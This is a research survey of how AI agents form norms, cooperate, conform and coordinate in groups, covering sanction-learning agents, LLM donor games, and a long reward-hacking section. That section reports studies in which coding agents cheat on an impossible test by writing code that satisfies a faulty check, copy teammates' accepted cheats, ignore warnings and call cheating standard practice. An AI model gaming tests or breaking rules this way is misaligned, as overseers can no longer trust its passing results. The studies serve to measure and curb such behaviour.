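In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the group decides what is taboo, whereas the researchers decided this in the berry experiment. Whenever one agent is close enough to hit another with a beam, it can show disapproval by firing or approval by not firing. All agents receive a record of these decisions and of what the deciding agent saw. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier, a network Ψ that estimates the probability that the group would punish what the agent sees.

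The agent then gets an extra reward for punishing what its classifier predicts the group would punish. If o is what it sees, the reward is

- +α if it fires and Ψ(o) is at least 0.5;
- −β if it fires and Ψ(o) is below 0.5;
- 0 if it does not fire.

In the main experiments, β was twice α, which creates a feedback loop. If agents happen to fire slightly more often at one kind of behaviour early on, the classifiers learn the pattern, agents earn more by firing at that behaviour again, and the pattern grows stronger.

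One of the two games has 16 agents and red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the larger its share of the field, so agents do best if they all plant the same one, but planting takes time that they could spend eating. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. An agent's colour shows which berry it last planted, but agents that have been eating without planting usually turn grey.

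Over 20 runs, the most common colour came to cover more than half the field on average, and agents with the classifier earned more than ordinary learners without it. But some populations settled on blue. If the berries grow equally fast, a berry is worth 1.5 points on average in a red or green field and only 1 in a blue one, so the norm these populations enforced left half their agents worse off than a red or green norm would have, and none better off.

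Testing an untrained agent would not help predict which colour wins, because the outcome depends on accidents of early learning. The calculations by Granovetter and by Flint and colleagues assume that an agent's responses stay fixed, but here the group changes them. The best available forecast would come from training many populations and counting how often each colour wins. After training, though, testing one agent may be enough. A tester could show its classifier pictures of red, green, blue and grey agents and see which ones it predicts the group will punish.

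The norms depended partly on Vinitsky and colleagues stopping the classifiers from learning after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the second game, which was about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One possible reason is that once punishment has eliminated a behaviour, the classifiers receive no more examples of it and stop predicting that the group will disapprove. Classifiers that learned only from punishments their own agent had seen also helped, but less than those with the public record.

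### Generosity over ten generations

Language models bring habits from their training, so testing a single one may reveal more about the norms its group will form. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested language models in a donor game. Twelve copies of a model start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, half of them choose how much to give to a partner, who receives twice that amount. The donor sees what its partner gave in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. It gets no record of its own past encounters, so generosity can benefit the giver only through reputation.

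Each agent begins by writing a one-sentence strategy. After the game, the six richest agents survive, and six new agents write theirs after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. This continues for ten generations. If everyone always gave everything, the average agent would finish a game with 30,720 units.

Over five runs per model, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more cooperative on average, while all five groups of GPT-4o agents became less so. In Gemini 1.5 Flash groups, cooperation sometimes rose and then fell sharply. One GPT-4o strategy from the first generation opened by giving 20 per cent, and one from the tenth opened by giving 6 per cent. The corresponding Claude strategies opened by giving 40 and 62 per cent.

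In the best run of each model, Claude was not much more generous at the start than Gemini, so first gifts alone do not explain the difference. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that new Claude agents tend to write more generous strategies than the survivors they learn from, while new GPT-4o agents write less generous ones. A tester could measure this without running a group by showing one new agent the same advice from survivors many times and recording whether its strategy gives more or less than theirs.

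Claude's results also differed between runs. Cooperation failed in the two runs where first-generation donations averaged 44 and 47 per cent, and grew in the three where they averaged 50, 53 and 54. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, although with five runs a split this neat would occur by chance one time in ten. If there is a threshold, it lies close to Claude's overall average of about 50 per cent. Even a very accurate measurement of the typical Claude agent would then leave it uncertain whether cooperation would grow in a particular group, and the twelve strategies in that group would be more informative.

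In another version, donors could spend some of their resources to remove twice that amount from their partner. Claude groups ended up richer than they did without this option, GPT-4o groups changed little, and Gemini groups lost heavily. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent. If the last figure covers all five runs, it amounts to about four punishments in 7,200 encounters. The threat alone may have been enough to make Claude groups richer, since the prompt warned agents that others might punish them. But Claude's runs varied so much that part of the gain may be luck. The number of punishments is a poor measure of whether punishment matters, because an effective threat makes punishment rare.

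### When the group punishes its punishers

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts Axelrod's game to natural language. Seven GPT-4 agents take a test worth about 50 points and can cheat for an extra 30. Everyone's scores and any cheating then become public, and the agents take turns discussing them. During the discussion, an agent can spend 20 points to deduct 90 from another. An agent therefore gains from cheating if it expects to be punished less than once for every three times it cheats.

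Horiguchi and colleagues told each agent how bold and vengeful it was on a scale of 1 to 7. Groups in which both traits were between 5 and 7 punished the most, but their behavior varied widely. In ten runs, a subset of the agents all punished one another, while in two runs nobody punished anyone. In two others, almost everyone cheated, and agents who punished cheating were punished themselves. The researchers report that the other agents considered punishing cheaters disruptive.

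They describe this as a kind of metanorm, but these agents punished those who objected to cheating, whereas Axelrod's punished those who tolerated it. This is closer to Boyd and Richerson's point that punishment can protect a harmful custom. Some of the punishment may have had a simpler motive, since the agents' stated reasons in other runs included protecting fellow cheats to improve their own scores.

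An agent's trait scores do not show whom it will punish. A better solo test would give the agent the record of a discussion in which everyone has cheated and one member has just punished another, then see whom it punishes. It is harder to find out how often such discussions arise. When Horiguchi and colleagues let personalities evolve as short descriptions instead of numbers, one of five populations kept a high proportion of cheats, while two quickly eliminated them. Human societies also differ substantially in their metanorms, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*.

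None of these simulated groups had more than 20 members. In the naming game, differences between runs disappeared as populations grew, and this could also happen with norms that rely on punishment.

Anagnou and Salge describe a 2025 study in which Piedrahita and colleagues examined costly punishment in a public goods game. Players in this game contribute to a shared fund, and each gains by letting the others contribute. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperated far less than some ordinary language models. Someone who chose a model by its solo reasoning scores could easily have picked one whose groups cooperated less.

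### Payoffs in the prompt

Anagnou and Salge's objection that payoffs in the prompt largely determine the outcome applies to all three studies of language models. Vallinder and Hughes told agents to maximise their units, and an agent's score determined whether its strategy survived in both their study and Horiguchi and colleagues' experiment. The prompt in the latter even specified the agents' vengefulness. Piedrahita and colleagues did not tell agents to maximise anything, but their prompt named the public goods game, which a model would probably recognise from its training data, so Barrie and Törnberg's doubt about the naming game applies here too.

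The objection is strong against the claim that the models invented these norms, but it accounts less well for the differences between groups. All three models in the donor game had the same payoffs and instructions, yet their groups developed differently. Vallinder and Hughes concede that one model's training data may have included more such games than another's, which could explain differences between models but not between five runs of Claude. The berry-foraging agents could not have recognised a game at all, although their designers rewarded punishment even more directly.

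Deployed agents often have no stated payoff. In Anagnou and Salge's example, a purchasing agent told to get a good deal may also try to help the supplier's agent. Which aim the agent favors depends partly on what the model learned to prioritize in training. Anagnou and Salge propose running the same situation with an explicit payoff and with only a general instruction, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning.

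Part of this can be tested with one agent. In a 2026 experiment by Bito and colleagues that Anagnou and Salge discuss, a model's peers in a simulated meeting argue for one option on a question with no correct answer, and then the model votes. Models voted with their peers more often when the vote was public instead of secret, when it would count in a performance review, or when they would continue working with the same colleagues. Five of the six models showed this sensitivity to approval, even though no points were at stake.

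Such a test can show that approval and disapproval would affect a model, but not which behaviour a group of these models would come to approve. To find that out, Anagnou and Salge recommend studying groups whose members can reward and punish one another. They also advise measuring what agents do after a sanction rather than what they say about it, because a language model may apologise, promise to change and then carry on as before.

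## Whether rule-following survives the example of other agents

Agents can also learn what a group allows just by watching the others, without any reward or punishment. Psychologists call it conformity when someone changes an answer or an action to match a group. In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Asch (1956) asked volunteers to compare the lengths of lines after several people secretly working for him had all given the same wrong answer. When Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 people in *The power of social influence*, 33 per cent of the answers were wrong, or 25 per cent when participants were paid for accuracy. The British Psychological Society notes that 75 per cent of Asch's participants gave in at least once, though 95 per cent resisted at least once.

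Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguished descriptive norms, which are what most others do, from injunctive norms, which are what most others approve or disapprove of. According to *Why should I when no one else does?*, a review of research on norms, a descriptive norm indicates what has worked for others, while an injunctive norm creates pressure by showing what the group expects. An agent that sees a colleague break a rule and go unpunished may get both reasons to copy it, learning that breaking the rule works and that nobody minds.

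### A test that honest code cannot pass

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied rule-breaking with programming problems from the published benchmark ImpossibleBench. One of the tests of the code expects a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. An agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by writing code that returns the wrong answer for that one input. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

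Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in the project's repository before running it. The first 14 experiments used only OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, which accounts for four fifths of all the agents.

Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if it had not. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33 per cent of agents cheated. In later rounds, 94 per cent cheated if the record contained an accepted cheat, and 4 per cent if it contained only honest work.

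The contrast between 94 and 4 per cent probably overstates the effect of the example. Some problems are more tempting to cheat on, so more cheats appear in their records and more readers of those records would cheat anyway. To avoid this, Vaid chose what the record contained in a later experiment. One accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent.

### One sentence in the instructions

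Teammates' example cannot explain the jump from 7 to 33 per cent, because agents in the first round had not yet seen anything their teammates had done. Vaid traced the jump to a sentence in the team instructions stating that a submission counts as accepted when it passes the visible tests. Experiment 3 added this sentence to the instructions for single agents and removed it from those for teams. The table shows the results of all three experiments.

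| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent working alone | 4 of 60 (7%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Agent in a team, empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) | 133 of 408 (33%) |

The four groups did not all work on the same problems, so small differences mean little. But the sentence greatly raised cheating both among agents working alone and among those in a team, while being in a team did not raise it with or without the sentence. In another experiment, team size had no visible effect: when the record was empty, 0 of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, as did 2 of 159 in teams of 256. A developer could have found the first-round problem by testing one agent alone with the instructions it would get in a team.

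The sentence cannot explain the effect of a teammate's cheat, because even without the sentence, 68 of 84 agents cheated after seeing a cheat labeled "accepted". But this experiment needed no live teammates, because Vaid planted the record using code from a cheater in the earlier teams. All 84 agents cheated when Vaid presented an accepted cheat as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 cheated when it was presented as their own earlier attempt. Most of the effect therefore does not depend on the cheat coming from someone else.

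Vaid concludes that evaluating agents in isolation misses this kind of misalignment, and recommends letting agents see others' graded work during evaluations. The recommendation is sound, because an agent tested in isolation would not have shown the effect of the accepted cheat. But a test with one agent could have shown it if it had included a planted file containing the cheat, so I read the study mainly as evidence against tests that leave out realistic context. Researchers still needed to run a population to find out how often the first cheat appears and how far it spreads.

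### How far the cheating spread

Vaid measured the spread in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted agent that always cheated, 64 that always submitted honest code, and 191 live agents. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. On one problem, the share of live agents that cheated grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, and the others 2 per cent.

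On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Each agent worked on only one problem, so these must have been separate networks, and the number of agents is consistent with four of the twelve networks running for four rounds. These networks also had a planted cheater, but no agent copied it. The result is useful evidence of how much contagion depends on the task, but weak evidence on whether a habit of cheating carries over to new work. If the 2 per cent figure includes these networks, part of the gap between 2 and 44 per cent comes from the difference between the problems.

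Other experiments tested whether the habit of cheating carries over to a new problem. Agents solved one problem, with or without an accepted cheat in view, and then a second whose record was empty. When both problems came up in the same conversation, 70 per cent of the agents that had seen the cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32 per cent of the rest. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, a gap that could be due to chance. Because the model's weights were fixed, the habit could reach the fresh agent only through the notes, and apparently little of it did.

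Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, calculated when a cheat will spread. They used reinforcement learning to train small models until the models cheated on coding tasks, then gave other models some of the cheating models' passing code as examples. Passing code from those other models could then serve as examples for the next agents.

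Suppose that a small share x of the passing code consists of cheats, and that each agent sees k examples. The chance that one of them is a cheat is about kx. Let θ be the chance that an agent which has seen one cheat submits a cheat itself, and u the chance that an agent which has seen none writes code that passes. The share of cheats in the next round of passing code is then about kxθ/u, so cheating multiplies in each round by

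R = kθ / u.

Cheating spreads if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1. With five examples and θ = 0.1, an agent that passes 80 per cent of easy tasks has an R of 0.63. If the same agent passes only 25 per cent of hard tasks, R is 2. Cheating can therefore die out on easy tasks but spread on hard ones, even if the agent responds to cheats in the same way on both.

In Vaid's tasks, honest code never passes, so every accepted entry in the record is a cheat. Most real programming tasks have an honest solution, which suggests that cheating would usually spread less easily than it did there. But seeing honest teammates fail can encourage an agent to cheat even when no teammate has cheated. When the record showed six honest teammates whose code had failed the test, 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

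### Rejections and warnings

Labelling a cheat as rejected reduced copying, but most agents still copied it. Vaid took an accepted cheat and added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the agent responsible had been penalised. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, 59 (34 per cent) cheated. The experiment had no comparison group with an empty record, so it is hard to tell how much seeing the rejected cheat contributed. The rate was much higher than the 6 per cent in teams without the acceptance sentence, but about the same as the 33 per cent in the first round of the original teams.

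Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating more, if they came in time. With one unlabelled cheat among six teammates' submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One chat message naming the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second message reduced it to 2. After the system had accepted the cheat, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. A similar note in the record itself, above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

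### Permission or a working method

When an agent sees a cheat labelled as accepted, the label suggests that cheating is allowed, and the code shows a way to pass a test that honest code fails. Vaid favours permission as the explanation but also considers the possibility that the record supplies a method. Several of the experiments varied the two separately.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
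|---|---|
| Neither the acceptance sentence nor a cheat | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Only the acceptance sentence | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| Only the cheat | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| The cheat and its label | 68 of 84 (81%) |
| The cheat and the acceptance sentence | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| The cheat, its label and the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Many agents needed only permission to cheat. The 30 that cheated after reading only the acceptance sentence had seen no cheat to copy, so they must have already known how. The warnings support this explanation too. Agents had the same method whether or not the cheat had a label, but acceptance made them far more likely to ignore the warning.

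Yet the cheat alone had a larger effect than the sentence alone, and agents copied it even when the record explicitly withdrew permission. This is hard to explain unless the code itself made cheating more likely, perhaps by suggesting an option the agent would not otherwise have considered. I think both explanations are partly right. The cheat alone does not isolate the effect of the method, though, because a teammate's behaviour can suggest permission even without a label. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat with no author given, cheating rose only from 4 to 12 of 60. Naming an accepted teammate as the author made no difference there, so something else must have made the later records more persuasive. It was possibly the code, since agents copied cheats by other agents much more often than cheats by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11).

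A rule that anyone knows how to break gives a cleaner test of permission. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, but the certified suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. All the suppliers were on the list, so an agent did not need an example to know how to pick a cheaper one.

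With a small fine, learning that another company had been caught and fined raised compliance from 8 to 92 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast and from 12 to 80 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. Learning that a peer had escaped an audit lowered compliance by 41 percentage points for Nemotron 3 Super and 28 for Grok, but had no statistically significant effect on the other ten models. So a peer's experience can change the behaviour of at least some models without teaching them a method. It may change the penalty they expect more than their sense of what is acceptable.

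This experiment also used written sentences about peers rather than live ones. A pressing deadline, which a solo test could easily include, reduced compliance more than any bad example did. Under a neutrally worded rule and weak enforcement, the deadline brought every model's compliance down to 9 per cent or less.

Besides the public votes described earlier, *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models follow their peers more when the peers know more. Six models voted on which fruit to display in a room, and five of them followed their peers more often when told in the prompt that the peers had already seen the room. Most of these models therefore respond both to what peers know and to what peers might think of them, so a tester who measured only one would miss part of the effect.

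### Which models copy

Models differed greatly in how they responded to an accepted cheat. The table gives the percentage that cheated in one of Vaid's later experiments.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-5.6-terra | gpt-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 17 | 9 |
| One | 96 | 58 | 86 |
| Three | 100 | 68 | 94 |

With no cheat in view, gpt-4.1 looked slightly more honest than gpt-5.6-terra, although that difference could be due to chance. After seeing one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 was clearly the less honest of the two, so a buyer who relied on the results without a cheat would have picked the wrong model for a team. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in view.

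Not all Claude models resist bad examples. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied one small model's cheats in 51 to 85 per cent of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw. Claude Opus 5 did so in 15 to 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in less than 1 per cent. A test that stopped at the first attempt would have understated GPT-5.5's cheating. When it could retry tasks it had failed the first time, it cheated in about 15 per cent of them after seeing three examples and 25 per cent after seeing ten.

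Hu and colleagues point out that a model may fail to copy a cheat because it is unable to, in which case the failure isn't evidence of honesty. Inability is unlikely to be the reason for Claude Opus 5.5 in Vaid's experiments, since it understood the faulty test well enough to report it.

Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, compared seven models on similar tasks. Each team had three live copies of a model and a scripted teammate, which said it had cheated, said it had reported the faulty test honestly, or stayed silent. Across 420 teams, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated when the teammate was silent, 66.2 per cent when it said it had cheated and 55.7 per cent when it said it had reported the test honestly.

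These averages are small because most models hardly changed their behaviour. The two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol always did and Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always did. DeepSeek V4 Pro changed a great deal, with 78 per cent of its agents cheating beside a silent teammate, 98 per cent beside one that cheated and 45 per cent beside an honest one. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents could not have responded to the message because none of them read it. In 86 per cent of cases they had written the cheat before first running the tests, and they submitted as soon as the tests passed.

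Having a silent teammate made little difference. DeepSeek agents cheated at almost the same rate beside one as they had alone in an earlier study with similar pressure, where the rate was 77.5 per cent. The rates may have been so high because every agent read that its task would be accepted once all the tests passed, a statement much like the sentence in Vaid's team instructions. Agents also read that they had already failed three times. The instructions forbade changing the test file but did not explicitly forbid writing code to satisfy the faulty test, so some agents may not have thought they were breaking a rule.

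Some agents adopted the scripted teammate's excuse as well as its behaviour. Among those that cheated, 13.7 per cent called cheating normal or standard practice after reading the teammate's confession, compared with 3.4 per cent when the teammate was silent. They often described it as their team's norm, based on a single message. Peer pressure was also a common reason in the moral discussions that Erisken and colleagues ran.

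### Following a wrong answer

Most research on conformity in language models concerns mistaken answers, where no rule is at stake. In an early example, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave 11 models 3,299 reasoning questions, alone and after six scripted peers had answered. For five representative models, all from 2024 or earlier, they counted how often an answer that was right alone became wrong:

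- when the peers gave a wrong answer: 23.5 per cent;
- when the peers had been right in earlier rounds and then gave a wrong answer: 31.3 per cent;
- when the peers had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer: 47.2 per cent.

In the last result, the models did the opposite of conforming, apparently because they had learned to treat their peers as unreliable. A single score for how strongly an agent follows others, such as De Marzo and colleagues' β, would not capture this effect of the peers' past record.

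The peers' group also matters. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open models against seven peers that all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3 per cent of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7 per cent when they belonged to the model's own group and 7.6 per cent when they belonged to another. The groups could be as arbitrary as "blue" and "green". Asking the models to reason before answering halved the rate for unlabelled peers, to 6.7 per cent, and removed most of the labels' effect.

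Models may also behave differently because they recognise the experiment. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports a version of Asch's line test in which no model followed the wrong majority until the prompt named the experiment. One model, gpt-oss-120B, then began to conform, sometimes stating the correct answer before giving the majority's wrong one. The coding experiments could have a similar weakness, because a model may have learned from published descriptions of ImpossibleBench that a test that contradicts its instructions is probably a trap.

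## Whether results hold with unfamiliar partners

A population test shows how agents behave with the partners the tester gave them. Agents that trained with those partners may have adapted to their habits and could do badly with unfamiliar ones. To check for this, researchers keep some partners out of training and introduce them only during the test.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in numerical order. They can see their partner's cards but not their own, so they depend on hints. To give a hint, a player points out every card of one colour or number in their partner's hand. A perfect score is 25, and three wrongly played cards end the game.

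Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with itself. They produced 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network's structure and the random starting point, and then paired every agent with every other. If Sᵢⱼ is the average score when agent i plays with agent j, then

self-play score = average of Sᵢᵢ over all agents,

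cross-play score = average of Sᵢⱼ over all pairs of different agents.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods produced agents that scored about 24 when playing with themselves, so self-play scores did not show which agents could work with strangers. The standard agents failed with one another because each had developed private conventions. For example, one agent hinted at a certain colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but another agent took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Either convention works if both players share it.

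Other-play changes training to discourage such conventions. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers. If they choose the same lever, they earn 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together settle on one of the nine, but strangers who pick among those nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the better choice for strangers because it is the only one both can single out.

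In general, other-play looks for the policy that maximises

average over φ of J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where J is the expected score, π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules unchanged. In Hanabi, φ swaps the colours. A convention that gives blue a special meaning fails in training if the partner sees blue as red, so the agents stop using it. But a convention that treats all colours alike can survive, and one agent still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play also requires someone to specify the relabellings in advance. Card prediction, the other addition in the table, trains agents to predict whether a card is safe to play or discard, which encourages them to rely on what they know.

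Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent's earlier cross-play score, 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

### Strangers with their own interests

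Hanabi players share one score, but in other settings an unfamiliar partner may also be selfish. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced about 85 tests, called scenarios, that cover competition, cooperation and mixtures of both.

Each scenario combines a physical environment, or substrate, with a background population of agents that the researchers trained separately. The agents under test, called the focal population, can train in the substrate as much as their developers like, but they meet the background population only during the test, when they can no longer learn. The researchers created the background agents by rewarding particular behaviours and sometimes adding simple rules. In the river-cleaning game Cleanup, for instance, one background agent cleans only if others do.

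In resident mode, focal agents are the majority, which tests whether their way of cooperating survives a few newcomers. In visitor mode they are the minority, which often tests whether they can recognise and follow local conventions. In one visitor scenario from the game with red, green and blue berries described earlier, four focal agents that prefer red join twelve background agents that plant green, and the focal agents do best if they accept the green convention. In a resident scenario from the same game, two visitors join fourteen focal agents.

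The main measure is the average return per focal agent,

R̄ = (1/m) Σ Rᵢ,

where m is the number of focal agents, Rᵢ is the total reward of focal agent i, and the sum leaves out the background agents. To compare scenarios, the researchers rescale this return so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually one that trained on the test scenario itself.

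Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: A3C, an established method; V-MPO, a newer method that had done very well on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, designed for groups. V-MPO did best on average, followed by OPRE and A3C. The researchers also trained "prosocial" versions, which maximised the group's average reward instead of their own.

Agents that did well with familiar partners did not reliably do well with new ones. In two games, prosocial versions of A3C and OPRE scored about as well in training as the selfish versions, but their scores fell closer to the random agent's in the test scenarios. They had only met cooperative partners, so selfish strangers could exploit them. In Cleanup, by contrast, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

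Prosocial agents scored lower overall, but the background agents generally earned more alongside them. The main measure does not count this benefit, so someone choosing an agent for its effect on others could reasonably disagree with the ranking.

The ranking changed when Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022), in *Melting Pot 2.0*, expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. A revised A3C, now called ACB, came first, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. The researchers think the main reason is that they gave ACB a component, already in V-MPO, that adjusts for differences in reward size. They also suggest that the new scenarios may have been harder for OPRE. Prosocial agents now did best in Stag Hunt, one of the two games where they had done badly the year before.

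Some of the rescaled scores are misleading. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best because it stayed out of the way of competent partners. In the game Coins, the random agent did so badly that every other agent appeared successful, although none had learned to cooperate.

### A contest for language-model agents

Concordia applies the same design to language models. Agents describe in words what they want to do, and a Game Master decides what happens and tells them what they observe. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents.

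Every agent ran on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, so the teams competed only on the code around it, such as how the agent stored memories or did calculations. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested them on hidden ones with different settings and partners. There were five kinds of situation:

- friends choosing a pub, when each has a favourite and some pubs may be closed;
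- merchants haggling over prices;
- workers deciding whether to strike, when a strike succeeds only if enough of them join;
- contestants on a reality show playing games such as the prisoner's dilemma;
- two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline the organisers called the rational agent, and most did about as well as it or worse.

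Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents stood out from the baseline mainly in persuasion, while the worst were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

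Smith and colleagues describe these results as a failure to generalise, but agents that scored low in scenarios requiring persuasion may never have been persuasive, even with familiar partners. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which is more direct evidence. But the hidden scenarios also differed in time, place and number of players, as well as in partners. Isolating the effect of the partners would require rerunning the public scenarios with only the background agents replaced.

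### Mixing models from different developers

All members of each group in the Concordia contest ran on the same language model, as did most of the populations in earlier sections. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that results often change when members run on different models, but not always for the worse.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game small enough to show why mixed pairs can fail. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 points and a wrong one costs them 10. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off as a free signal, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. If Bob reads the light as Alice intended with probability p, signalling earns on average

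10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points, so signalling is better only if p is above 0.75. Two strangers with no agreed code have p = 0.5 and can expect nothing from it. (Each player can also end the game early for a point or less.)

Gemini 3 Pro always used the light to mean a cat, which worked perfectly with a copy of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini turned the light on for a cat and GPT-5.2 guessed a dog. Each had reasoned that its own reading was the natural one. A test with copies would have given Gemini's strategy the top score, even though removing the wall is safer with an unfamiliar partner.

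Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions. The agents consistently removed the wall, and mixed pairs earned the guaranteed 5 points. But in games that required players to form a convention during play, the same instruction made the agents too cautious.

Newer models have done much better in more complex games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models two hours to write a program that would play a cooperative game. Each model could test its program only with a copy of that program, but was told it would play with others written independently. On one layout of a cooking game, agents trained by ordinary self-play had scored 172 with themselves and 36 in cross-play. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 with themselves and 196 in cross-play.

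Programs by different models also worked together. In both the cooking game and a card game called Yokai, mixed pairs did better than any earlier method's agents had done, even in cross-play with each other. The best mixed pairs combined programs by Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Some mixed pairs still scored lower than programs paired with copies of themselves.

This success depended on telling the models to aim for it. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise only the self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores but a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. Self-play scores alone may therefore be especially misleading for programs written by more capable models.

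Models may also coordinate because they have read about the same games in training. But Astra could not name any of the cooking layouts, and the programs still coordinated well on two new ones. Greater capability does not fully explain the results either. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote programs that cooperated well in the kitchen, but in the cat-and-dog game it chose the safe option far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

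In longer tasks where agents have to communicate, mixing models has made teams worse at acting together. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, placed teams in a survival game with exploring, crafting and fighting. Some tasks required two or more agents to act together or in quick succession. All six mixed teams scored lower on these joint tasks than uniform teams of the same models, by 3.3 percentage points on average. The drop is substantial, since even Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, scored only 17.5 to 23.4 per cent in uniform teams. On the game's other tasks, most mixed teams did better than the uniform ones.

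Mixing models can help when agents need to act differently from each other. Copies of one model tend to struggle with this, as *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) also reports. Yuan and colleagues used a task in which two Qwen agents had to divide up the work. Replacing one of them with a Gemma agent improved every method they had compared with their own. Using a weaker Qwen model instead brought no significant improvement, so the partner had to be capable as well as different.

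Mixed groups can also combine what different models know. On formal logic questions, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that eight-agent groups made up of several models beat the best single-model group by up to 14 percentage points, so testing only single-model groups would have underestimated how well mixed groups perform.

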